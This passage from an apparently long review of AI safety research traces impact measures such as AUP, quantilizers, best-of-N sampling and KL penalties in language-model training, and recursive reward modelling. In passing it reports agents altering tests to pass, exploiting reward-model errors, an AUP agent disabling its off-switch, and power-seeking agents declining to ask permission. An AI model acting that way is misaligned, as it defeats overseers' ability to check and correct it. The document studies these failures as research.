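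One remedy is to make the robot's perception less precise, so that rooms with different air look the same to it. But people care about some things that are hard to perceive, such as a poisonous gas, to use Krakovna's example.

Butterfly effects are harder to deal with. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that any computer doing important work warms the air, which alters later weather. It also changes when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. No action has a low impact if the measure counts all these effects, but if it leaves them out, an agent that predicts better than its designers could cause such effects on purpose without being penalized. The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to restrict how well the agent models the consequences of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

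Turner thought that many of his critics still thought of impact as a change in the state of the world, whereas AUP measures changes in what an agent can achieve. He asked them to compare two events. In one, a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach rotates by 180 degrees. In the other, the planet is ruined except for what one person needs to survive. Relative reachability treats the rotation as an enormous impact, because every state that was reachable before is now out of reach. But the rotation barely changes what a person can achieve, while ruining the planet changes it a great deal.

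He also asked what would happen if the agent's only auxiliary goal were to stay switched on. Krakovna agreed that her worry about air molecules did not apply to that goal, because it wasn't random. So the objection is strong against random goals and weaker against AUP in general, but the designer still has to choose good goals.

Krakovna thought the best way to find out whether these problems were fatal was to test impact measures in environments larger than grid worlds, such as Atari games. Turner's SafeLife experiments came close to that in 2020, and a commenter later cited them as evidence against the pessimists. SafeLife's closest equivalent to irrelevant change is the yellow cells that appear at random, and AUP handled those well. But nobody knows whether the learned summary that supplied AUP's auxiliary goal would also filter out irrelevant changes in a real room, such as the movement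 of air.

### Safe, useful and free of human values

Rohin Shah had raised a broader objection in a newsletter in March 2019. He thought it hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (able to let the agent do something worthwhile) all at once. Researchers were clearly aiming for objectivity and safety, he wrote, but had little to say about usefulness. In the discussion with Turner, he predicted that AUP would block most interesting plans, including harmless ones, and that loosening it enough to allow the harmless plans would also allow catastrophic ones.

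Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thought that what counts as a bad side effect in the real world was too complicated to capture in a formula, and he read AUP as aiming only to prevent catastrophes. On that reading, an AUP agent would not be safe to use for inventing a better widget or advancing someone's career, because it might do plenty of ordinary damage in the process. It would be worth running only for tasks that reduce the risk of something much worse. Dai added that researchers often don't say whether they want a system that is safe for everyone or one that is safe enough for an emergency.

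Filan suspected that building what people care about into an impact measure, the obvious way to make it useful again, would defeat its purpose. A workable measure would need to describe the world much as people do when they judge it, and getting that description would take about as much human input as learning their values. A designer with that much input could train the agent on those values and leave out the penalty.

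Krakovna replied that an impact measure can depend on human values as long as it is easier to build than a full account of them. She pointed to RLSP, a method that infers what people want from the state in which the agent finds the world, without anyone having to label anything. For example, if a vase is still whole in a room that people have used for years, they have probably been taking care not to break it. A commenter called Vaniver similarly suggested that people might find it easier to teach a machine how different two situations are than which is better.

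Turner later conceded part of this. He wrote that whether it is worse to harm a pigeon or a cat depends on human values, and that a vase broken on the other side of the planet does not affect an agent's own abilities. By then he distinguished between preventing side effects in general and preventing an agent from gaining power, and he cared more about the latter. He agreed that preventing ordinary side effects would ultimately require some knowledge of what things mean to people.

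His preferred version of AUP, which penalises an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, met another objection. An event matters to people if it changes what they can achieve. The penalty is needed only because the agent's goal differs from theirs, so the agent's abilities may be a poor guide to what people can achieve.

An impact measure that works everywhere without human input is therefore hard to defend. Krakovna's more modest version remains defensible, because nobody in the discussion showed that learning what counts as damage is as hard as learning everything people want.

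### Who would keep the penalty switched on

Turner's own list was largely about incentives. An impact penalty takes time to implement and computing power to run, and its designers have to start with a cautious setting and relax it slowly. In SafeLife, about a fifth of the agent's training went to the auxiliary goal alone. Developers in a hurry could avoid all of this by leaving the penalty out. Turner imagined a world in which many groups can build powerful AI but none can align it. Low-impact agents might help people through that period, but the first group to relax the penalty too far, or to drop it, would cause a catastrophe.

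Abram Demski compared the weight of the penalty to a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other. He did not want the future to depend on everyone keeping the slider near the safe end. He would have preferred a method whose best setting gives people the most of what they want, so that nobody gains by changing it. He granted that this might be unattainable and that impact measures could still be worth having as a backup.

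As a backup, though, Demski favoured mild optimisation, the approach behind quantilizers. An agent with an impact penalty still searches as hard as it can for the highest total score. If the penalty has a gap, the agent will tend to find it, and closing one gap often leads the agent to another. Armstrong's penalty-cancelling subagent is an example. A quantilizer might cause a disaster through carelessness, whereas an agent with a good impact measure would try to avoid one, but Demski thought carelessness was the easier problem to solve.

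These objections about lost performance apply to nearly every safety method that makes a system slower or weaker, but Christiano's objection is specific to impact measures. In the passage that Turner's post quotes, Christiano describes what he considered the most likely bad outcome, in which AI makes the world change faster and faster until people no longer understand it or have any say in where it is going. People in that position would want AI systems that help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new technologies, all of which have large effects. He could not see in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the good ones.

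He thought low impact made sense if everyone had already agreed not to transform the world and was worried about doing so by accident. He considered that situation unlikely. Under his argument, impact measures could still be useful for a cleaning robot that should avoid breaking vases, but there is much less reason to expect them to help with the largest risks.

### Turner's successive judgements

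By 2020 Turner agreed with much of this. He still thought the ideal was clear and that a simple equation might capture it, though he saw a decent chance that no airtight equation existed. But he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Commenting on an interview in which two other researchers had been pessimistic, he wrote that he had no good explanation of how the method would scale up or how to get every developer to use it.

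Turner continued his research on impact measures mainly because it was making him less confused. Matthew Barnett's *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* had listed the benefits such research might bring, and the one that appealed most to Turner was "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. People used to argue about whether AI would seek power by pointing out that chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet. After Turner's theorems, they could ask whether most reward functions make it optimal to gain control, and then whether the assumptions behind that result hold for real systems. Turner was also struck that an agent in SafeLife had become careful just by preserving its ability to pursue one more or less arbitrary goal. If something so simple worked, he thought, researchers had probably misunderstood the environments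 they were using.

His 2022 retrospective on his PhD was much harsher. He called AUP "pointless" for aligning AGI, although he still thought the SafeLife result was cool. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking far earlier. He had stayed with problems with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good, and had put off working out how the whole alignment problem fitted together. He had also worried too much about leaving himself open to criticism.

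That spring a colleague, Quintin Pope, had shown Turner a different way of thinking about how people come to have values, and Turner gave it about a 5 per cent chance of leading fairly directly to a solution. He then noticed that he had become more pessimistic about AUP, iterated amplification and several other approaches, though no new result had prompted the change and Pope's idea supplied no specific objection to any of them. He explained that he had never had much hope for them and could now admit it. His account is unusually frank about how a researcher came to leave a field, but it is poor evidence about whether AUP works.

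Someone, almost certainly Krakovna, replied in agreement that impact measures were not very useful for alignment apart from deconfusion, and said they had moved on too. The writer had often shown Turner's power-seeking paper to researchers at DeepMind, where Krakovna worked, and Krakovna has described recommending it to a colleague there. She had discussed both of her side-effects papers on AXRP only a year earlier, in May 2021.

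The respondent did not accept that Turner should have stopped his work on power-seeking sooner. Turner thought it sounded absurd that alignment would have failed without his theorems. The respondent found it plausible, since others might build on the theorems to design systems without incentives to seek power. The respondent also argued that a formal paper was much better than an informal essay for convincing machine-learning researchers that the problem was real. Krakovna later told Turner that she had not understood his theory until he wrote it up as a paper.

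Turner meanwhile came to reject an assumption behind both lines of work, that the reward function is the agent's goal. He now thinks his papers made a serious mistake in assuming this, because reward strengthens some of a network's behaviour during training, and the network need not learn to pursue either reward or whatever the reward function describes. By October 2024 he sometimes imagined retracting the power-seeking paper, in case it misled people about what training produces.

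This criticism damages the theory more than the method. A theorem about optimal agents may have little bearing on a trained network that isn't optimal and has no single goal. Even if reward is only a training signal, a penalty can still shape behaviour, as AUP's did in SafeLife. But the penalty no longer guarantees that a capable system will keep avoiding impact in situations unlike those it trained on.

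Turner's October 2024 reflections also discuss how AI had changed since he began in 2018. At that time, he expected advanced AI to come from agents that learned by trial and error in simulated games and then moved into robots. Such an agent would know about vases only what it learned from its reward. Language models instead learned ordinary human concepts from text. He now found the vase-breaking robot quaint, because a robot built on a language model would be unlikely to understand that its owner wants a clean room but take the request so literally that it smashed things to save time. It might still break a vase by misjudging what its arm was about to do.

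He left open the possibility that people might want a language-model agent to check with them before doing anything with large consequences, and that AUP could help train that habit. He added that simply asking the agent to check might be enough.

### Measures for larger worlds

AUP was hard to apply to such an agent in practice. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, observed that impact measures had been confined to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, largely because using them requires knowing the state of the world. An agent that works across the internet sees only a small part of what it affects, and its designers can't list the possible states.

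Osogami therefore proposed to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human check. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very little risk, then a sequence of 100 probably does too, and the limit can rise by one. The agent's actions are easy to count even when no one can observe their effects. An agent that had to stop after every 50 actions could not complete a 100-step plan to seize control without at least one check, though a person might not recognise the plan from its first half. The proposal also assumes that developers can exclude actions that are dangerous on their own. That seems feasible for a robot with a few dozen movements, but much less so for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

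Other researchers applied impact measures in new settings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), a study of altruism in artificial agents, uses the stepwise inaction baseline from Krakovna and Turner, which compares each action with doing nothing for one step. Its agent estimates the consequences of an action by imagining them before it acts, and is penalized only for harmful changes. This is reasonable for an agent meant to help others, but an agent using Turner's losses-only version of AUP disabled its off-switch.

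AUP itself has a place in a larger design by Nayebi, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Defer to people.
2. Preserve their access to the off-switch.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Keep its impact low, according to an extended form of AUP.
5. Do its task, for a limited reward.

The extended form of AUP uses the agent's beliefs about the world, which partly answers Osogami's complaint. The strict order addresses how heavily to weight the penalty. If the task can earn at most 1 point and the agent multiplies its low-impact score by 1,000, an action that lowers that score by 0.01 loses 10 points, which no success at the task can offset. AUP also has a smaller role here than in Turner's version, because a separate objective covers the off-switch.

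Nayebi's proofs don't show how an agent would learn accurate versions of these objectives. If the low-impact score rose or fell with every stirred air molecule, strict priority would make matters worse, because the agent would prefer to do nothing whenever the three objectives above it were satisfied whether or not it acted. Nayebi regards learning the objectives as an ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering good data and evaluating the results well. That may be right, but the pessimists of 2019 expected this to be the difficult part.

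*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* carries AUP's general idea, a penalty for departing from a cautious default, over to the supervision of language-model agents.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026), Balogh tried to measure how an agent's actions affect people's futures. This is closer to what AUP's critics had asked for than measuring the agent's own abilities. In one of his simulated worlds, an agent has its own task, but people sometimes ask it for water, which may be poisoned, and it must serve each request within two steps. For every action, the agent works out the least harm it can still guarantee if it acts well from then on, and converts this into a score between 0 and 1. If any actions score at least one-half, it may take only those.

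Suppose someone has just asked for water, two steps remain and the water is poisoned.

| Action | Grade for the immediate effect | Grade with later effects included |
|---|---|---|
| Give the person the water | 0 | 0 |
| Rush through its own task and drop the request | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do its own task at normal speed | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

If the agent carries on with its own task, it harms nobody at first, but it leaves itself too little time to fetch clean water. The stepwise baseline missed delayed effects of this kind. When Balogh removed the part of the calculation that looks ahead, the agent sometimes failed to help people when it could have. With that part included, protected agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

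Balogh also examined when a penalty is enough. A fixed penalty works only if the agent's own rewards have an upper limit, because an agent that loses 100 points for breaking a rule will still break it to gain 101. Armstrong and Levinstein had capped the task's utility for that reason in 2017. Balogh's agent instead treats the grade as a veto, which no reward can outweigh.

The result depends on a world small enough to describe completely. The agent receives each situation labelled as one of 27 types, and Balogh left the problem of recognising the same type in differently worded requests to later work. He also had to define harm himself. His agents therefore show how a well-specified measure can survive further learning, but not how to specify one for an office or a hospital.

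### Asking before acting

Turner's alternative, telling a language model to ask before acting, looks attractive compared with these complex methods. The model can already distinguish serious side effects, such as deleting a customer database, from trivial ones, such as warming the air. If it reliably asked before causing serious ones, most of the side effects in the old examples would never happen. This would do less to prevent power-seeking, which Turner came to care about more, because an agent trying to gain power would have a reason not to ask.

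Even an agent willing to tell people about its consequential actions has to recognise each one as it comes up. If it takes 500 such actions in a month and misses one in 100, it will take about five without telling anyone.

Developers have begun to mark some of these actions in advance. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software, lets the supplier of a tool label it as read-only or destructive. The labels are advisory, so an agent can ignore them. Other systems enforce limits from outside the model by giving each tool call only the permissions it needs, or by blocking calls that are hard to reverse. The reachability measures were also based on reversibility, but relative reachability was supposed to calculate it for any action in any world, while these systems judge particular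 calls to particular tools.

Penalties have also returned in training, again in a narrower form. *RLVP* (2026) trained language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a record before changing it, or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Breaking these rules did not affect whether the agent completed its task. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to do the tasks but broke the rules along the way. Adding a penalty for each violation made nearly all episodes free of violations, and success remained high.

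On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. However, the small model tested rarely completed the task with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent can be both careful and useful on difficult work. The method also needs rules that a program can check, so it would not protect a vase that nobody had thought to write a rule about. Impact measures were originally meant to provide that kind of protection.

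Asking for clarification seems harder to teach than following a rule. *Small agents should know what their tools do* includes tasks where the user's request could refer to more than one contact, such as two people called Sam. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant on new tasks of this kind. One explanation from earlier research is that training a model to predict the next word teaches it to fill gaps with something plausible. Larger models may ask more readily than these small ones, but other researchers who trained agents on conversations full of clarifying questions also found that a model must see examples of vague requests before it learns to notice them.

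## What language-model training kept of quantilizers, 2020 to 2026

Some methods used in language-model training resemble quantilizers, and they are closer matches and far more widely used than the methods that resemble impact measures. Developers can improve a model's answers with best-of-N sampling, or with reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Both methods keep the system near a base distribution, which here is the answers the original model would give. Best-of-N has almost the same guarantee as a quantilizer, but the penalty has a much weaker one.

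### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The reward model is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, so its score is a proxy objective.

An answer can win only if the model writes it at least once. If the model writes it with probability p on each try, the chance that it appears among N independent tries is

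1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

Best-of-N therefore makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, however highly the reward model scores it. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap. The two methods can be compared on the earlier example, in which the top-scoring of 1,000 equally likely actions is a catastrophe:

| Method | Chance of catastrophe | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 950.5 |
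| Best-of-10 | Just under 1% | 909.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 995.5 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 990.6 |

The quantilizer scores higher than best-of-N under the same cap, as Taylor proved. But best-of-N is easier to run because it doesn't require estimating where the top tenth of all possible answers begins.

Best-of-N requires the model to write N answers for every one it delivers. Developers can avoid this by training a model to imitate the selected answers, as Llama 2's developers did, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). The new model needs only one try, but it imitates imperfectly, so its answers are no longer guaranteed to be at most N times as likely as they were under the original model.

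As with a quantilizer, the guarantee weakens over repeated choices and is only as good as the base distribution. A language model imitates text people wrote, including fiction and bad advice, so a designer can't assume its answers are mostly safe.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. People compare pairs or small sets of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used an early version to make a model continue stories in a more positive tone. They expected that maximising a score for positive tone alone would produce incoherent text, so they trained the model on a modified reward:

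R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r is the reward model's score. The probability of the answer is π(y|x) under the new model and ρ(y|x) under the original model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the new model is twice as likely as the original to write an answer, the penalty for that answer is β × log 2, or about 0.69β.

The average of this log ratio over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

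KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The KL divergence between the new model and the original is zero if they behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the original would rarely have written. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The method worked well enough to spread. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

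The penalised reward also has an exact optimum, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe as an exponential tilting of the original distribution:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β = 1 and two answers are equally likely at first. If one scores a point more than the other, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely. Now suppose a disastrous answer starts with a probability of one in a million, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 20 points more than every other answer. Its probability rises to about 99.8 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give the same answer a probability of at most one in 10,000.

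If the reward model's scores differ by at most w points, no answer becomes more than e^(w/β) times as likely. Unlike the quantilizer's cap, this one depends on the scores.

### What a KL limit allows

Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Suppose the limit is 1.06 nats. A model can stay within it while raising the probability of a catastrophic answer from one in a million to one in ten, if it makes all the other answers less likely in proportion:

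0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.000001) + 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.999999) ≈ 1.151 − 0.095 ≈ 1.06

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each answer it can give by 1/q, so its KL divergence is log(1/q). At 1.06 nats, q is about 0.35, so every answer becomes less than three times as likely. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N.

| Method | KL divergence | Highest possible chance of the catastrophic answer |
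|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 0.35 | 1.06 | 2.9 in a million |
| Best-of-7 | 1.09 | 7 in a million |
| Any model within the limit | 1.06 | 1 in 10 |

The difference arises because KL divergence is an average of logarithms. If an answer has become 100,000 times as likely and now comes up one time in ten, it adds only about 1.15 to the average, a tenth of the natural logarithm of 100,000. A quantilizer instead limits how many times more likely any single answer can become.

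Training often allows much more than 1.06 nats. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats in one experiment, which would let an answer's probability rise from one in a million to about 63 per cent. A quantilizer with the same divergence would keep it below 0.3 per cent. Training will raise a dangerous answer's probability this way only if the reward model overrates that answer, but quantilizers were designed for that situation.

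The stricter cap of best-of-N does not seem to reduce reward much. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average reward possible at each level of KL divergence, and best-of-N stayed close to it throughout the paper's experiments. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines when best-of-N and the KL-constrained optimum become nearly the same distribution as answers get longer. Even when they do, the penalised model may still exceed the N-fold cap, because two distributions can be close on average and differ greatly on one answer in a million.

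### What happened when optimisation went too far

The best-known experiment on these methods is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It used models from the GPT-3 family to measure how the true quality of answers changes as a model optimises a proxy harder. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers the gold model scored higher. They optimised the language model's answers using only the score from one of these smaller models.

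The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At 25 nats all the improvement would be gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

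At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the model's proxy score but did not improve its gold score. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so the same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model.

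These curves support the warning in *Embedded Agency* about a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails. But they don't test the quantilizer's guarantee, which concerns rare disasters. A gold score is an average, so common small faults can lower it. Gao and colleagues mention models that write very long answers when people would prefer short ones. If half the original answers are too long, an N-fold cap on the increase in any answer's probability still allows all the selected answers to be too long.

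### When the reward model's errors are extreme

Kwa and colleagues divided the reward model's score into the answer's true value and an error. They found that whether a KL penalty can be relied on depends largely on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. Errors are light-tailed if this probability falls at least exponentially, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

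Suppose a model raises its average score by 10 points purely by giving overrated answers. These answers must make up a tenth of its output if they are overrated by 100 points, but only a hundredth if they are overrated by 1,000. The table shows the KL divergence needed for this when the original probability of an answer overrated by t points is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail).

| Overrated by | Share of answers needed | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
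|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the model can give ever rarer and more overrated answers until the penalty almost disappears. Nearly all its other answers stay the same, so its true performance doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and prove that such a model exists for any heavy-tailed reward. But if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit.

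A quantilizer would have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied a system that, like a quantilizer, accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone, and average true value falls back to where it started. The cap on harm still holds, but the user takes on more risk with no benefit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. The best answer they found by search was so improbable that giving it 1 per cent of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. They could search only a tiny part of the possible answers, and future reward models may have heavier tails. Light tails also make it puzzling that Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happened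 because errors and true value are related in practice.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined that possibility in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that selecting for a high score still raises true value when true value and error are jointly normal and true value varies more than the error. If true value has a variance of 4 and an unrelated error has a variance of 1, answers with very high scores have a true value of about 80 per cent of the score. If the two have a covariance of 1, this falls to about 71 per cent. The paper calls this case benign because the answers keep getting better, even though the correlation between score and true value disappears among the top answers.

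That reassurance doesn't apply to all light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to overrated mediocre answers, so selecting more strongly for high scores stops helping. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur on poor answers, and true value falls to its minimum, faster when the errors have a lighter tail. A developer therefore needs to know which answers the reward model gets wrong as well as how large its errors can be.

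### How much optimisation is safe

Developers rarely know either of these things. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, and they call for a principled limit on optimising general-purpose AI. They argue that objectives never capture exactly what developers want and that training never achieves the objective exactly. They also consider it plausible that strong optimisation makes things worse by default. The formal results support their uncertainty about when harm begins better than they support this last claim, because some kinds of error are harmless.

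Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the question from the other side. They ask how much information a designer would have to put into an objective before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. Their answer is a lower bound:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

D reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Any single safe outcome the designer describes will probably be unachievable, so the objective has to cover about 1/p alternatives. The paper suggests that for an agent that maintains a company's software, one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

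The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. Human preferences don't meet this assumption, because a person who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number of alternatives may stay just as large, but only if the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible. The size of the bound in practice is therefore quite uncertain.

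They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from simple behaviour that reflects no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes, and add a KL penalty for departing from it. However little information the designer can supply, some combination of objective and optimisation strength does better than the simple behaviour. This supports Taylor's hope that an agent with a flawed objective can be useful if it doesn't optimise too hard. The result doesn't show how to choose the strength, which was also the difficulty with q.

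### Descent or resemblance

Taylor proposed quantilizers several years before OpenAI applied these methods to language models, but the evidence mostly suggests that the later work did not come from hers. Ziegler and colleagues credit the KL constraint to Jaques and colleagues, who had used reinforcement learning to train models for music and dialogue. Kwa and colleagues list older uses in reinforcement learning, including an algorithm from 2015, the year Taylor proposed quantilizers. In those uses, the constraint keeps an agent near the behaviour that produced its data, so that its estimates of which actions are good stay reliable.

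The stated reasons for the penalty overlap only partly with Taylor's. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to keep the model's answers varied and to stop it from producing text unlike anything the reward model had seen in training. The second reason resembles Taylor's concern about unusual actions, but they did not claim a bound on unknown harm. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) justifies the penalty differently, treating the original model as prior beliefs, the reward as evidence, and training as a way to approximate the updated beliefs.

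Christiano, who co-wrote both of the OpenAI papers with Amodei, was debating alignment with MIRI's researchers in the same period. Gao and colleagues cited Taylor's paper in 2022 among several proposals for reducing over-optimisation, and Marklund and colleagues cited it among ways of limiting optimisation. But neither paper presents quantilizers as the origin of best-of-N or the KL penalty. Language-model developers probably arrived at the same idea independently, for more practical reasons.

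### Loosening the penalty

The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the KL penalty as typical of RLHF. The penalty is used because a model that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers also train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. Wrong scores are less likely on these problems, and a strong penalty can stop the model from finding solutions that the original model would seldom have tried.

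*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) therefore weakens the penalty wherever the original model was unsure what to write next. In tests on adding long numbers, this worked better than the standard penalty. Addition is a very simple task, so the result is weak evidence of how developers train large reasoning models.

The change is less drastic than the title suggests. If the original model gave ten digits equal probability, always choosing one of them makes that digit only ten times as likely. Where the original model gave one option nearly all the probability, the penalty still strongly discourages very unlikely alternatives. But the ratios multiply over a whole answer, so ten such choices can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely.

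Lowering β everywhere weakens the guarantee much faster. If scores differ by at most one point, the penalised optimum can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1 and 485 million times as likely at β = 0.05. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no penalty, which leaves no fixed cap. Their training algorithm, PPO, still discouraged large changes from one update to the next, but it measured each change against the previous version of the model. An answer that becomes 10 per cent more likely with each update will be almost 14,000 times as likely after 100 updates.

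Checking answers with a program doesn't restore the quantilizer's cap on how much more likely a bad action can become. A coding agent can pass tests by altering them, and Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents doing this. If the original model would alter the tests once in 100,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 1,000. Training that rewards every pass and doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original could make altering the tests routine.

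## What scalable oversight and reasoning models kept of iterated amplification, 2018 to 2026

Iterated amplification combined a method for judging difficult work with a method for improving a model. Christiano needed both because the person in each round was supposed to keep the resulting model trustworthy. After 2018, researchers mostly developed the two separately, and the methods for improving models spread much more widely.

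### Recursive reward modelling

RLHF works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to extend it to tasks that people can't judge unaided. People train a first agent, A₁, on tasks they can evaluate. A₁ then helps them evaluate a more capable agent, A₂, which later helps with A₃, and so on. If A₂ writes fantasy novels, agents trained earlier might summarise the plot, check the grammar and track each character's development, so that people can rate a novel without reading all of it.

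Leike and colleagues called this an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. It keeps the repeated rounds and the human judge. But the person and the assistants only evaluate the result, so they no longer have to be able to do the task. This assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues thought this was true of many tasks, but noted that it can fail for yes-or-no questions unless the agent also has to explain its answer.

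The person still has to split the evaluation into parts that cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, A₂ can get a high score for a novel with an incoherent last chapter. Leike and colleagues suggested using another agent to look for such gaps. They left open whether mistakes would accumulate from one round to the next. If each assistant caught only 95 per cent of the flaws its predecessor would have caught, the assistant ten rounds later would catch about 60 per cent of the flaws the first would have caught (0.95¹⁰). Ji and colleagues add that people would need tools to look inside both the agent and the reward model, in case either became deceptive.

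People also do a smaller share of the work in each round. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes the method as removing people entirely after the first round. But in the 2018 design, a person gives feedback on every new agent, with help from the previous one. Without that feedback, all human judgement would come from the training of the first and weakest agent.

### Book summaries and critiques

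OpenAI tried a version of this on a realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole novels. Leike and Christiano managed the team. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and repeated the process until only one summary was left. If each level shortens the text eightfold, a 100,000-word novel becomes about 200 words after three levels.

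The researchers trained the model on sample summaries written by people and on people's comparisons between pairs of the model's own summaries. At the higher levels, people read only the summaries from the level below. Collecting the same data from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. On average, the best model's summaries were clearly worse than the human-written ones, but more than 5 per cent received a 6 and more than 15 per cent a 5, scores that readers sometimes gave to human-written summaries.

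Mistakes did accumulate, and summaries of whole books scored lower than the model's work on any single level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal because its input included too little of the chapter to make this clear. The lowest-level summaries could also leave out a detail that matters only at the end of a mystery novel. Training on every level did not help much, since a model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages and their combined summary did about as well.

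Wu and colleagues described their method as a specific form of iterated amplification, but it left out two of the hardest parts. A fixed program split the task, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a person or a model could find a good split. They never trained a model to summarise a book in one go, the step Christiano called distillation. Distillation would have needed a model that could take in a whole book, and would have saved little computation because most of the work was at the lowest level of the task.

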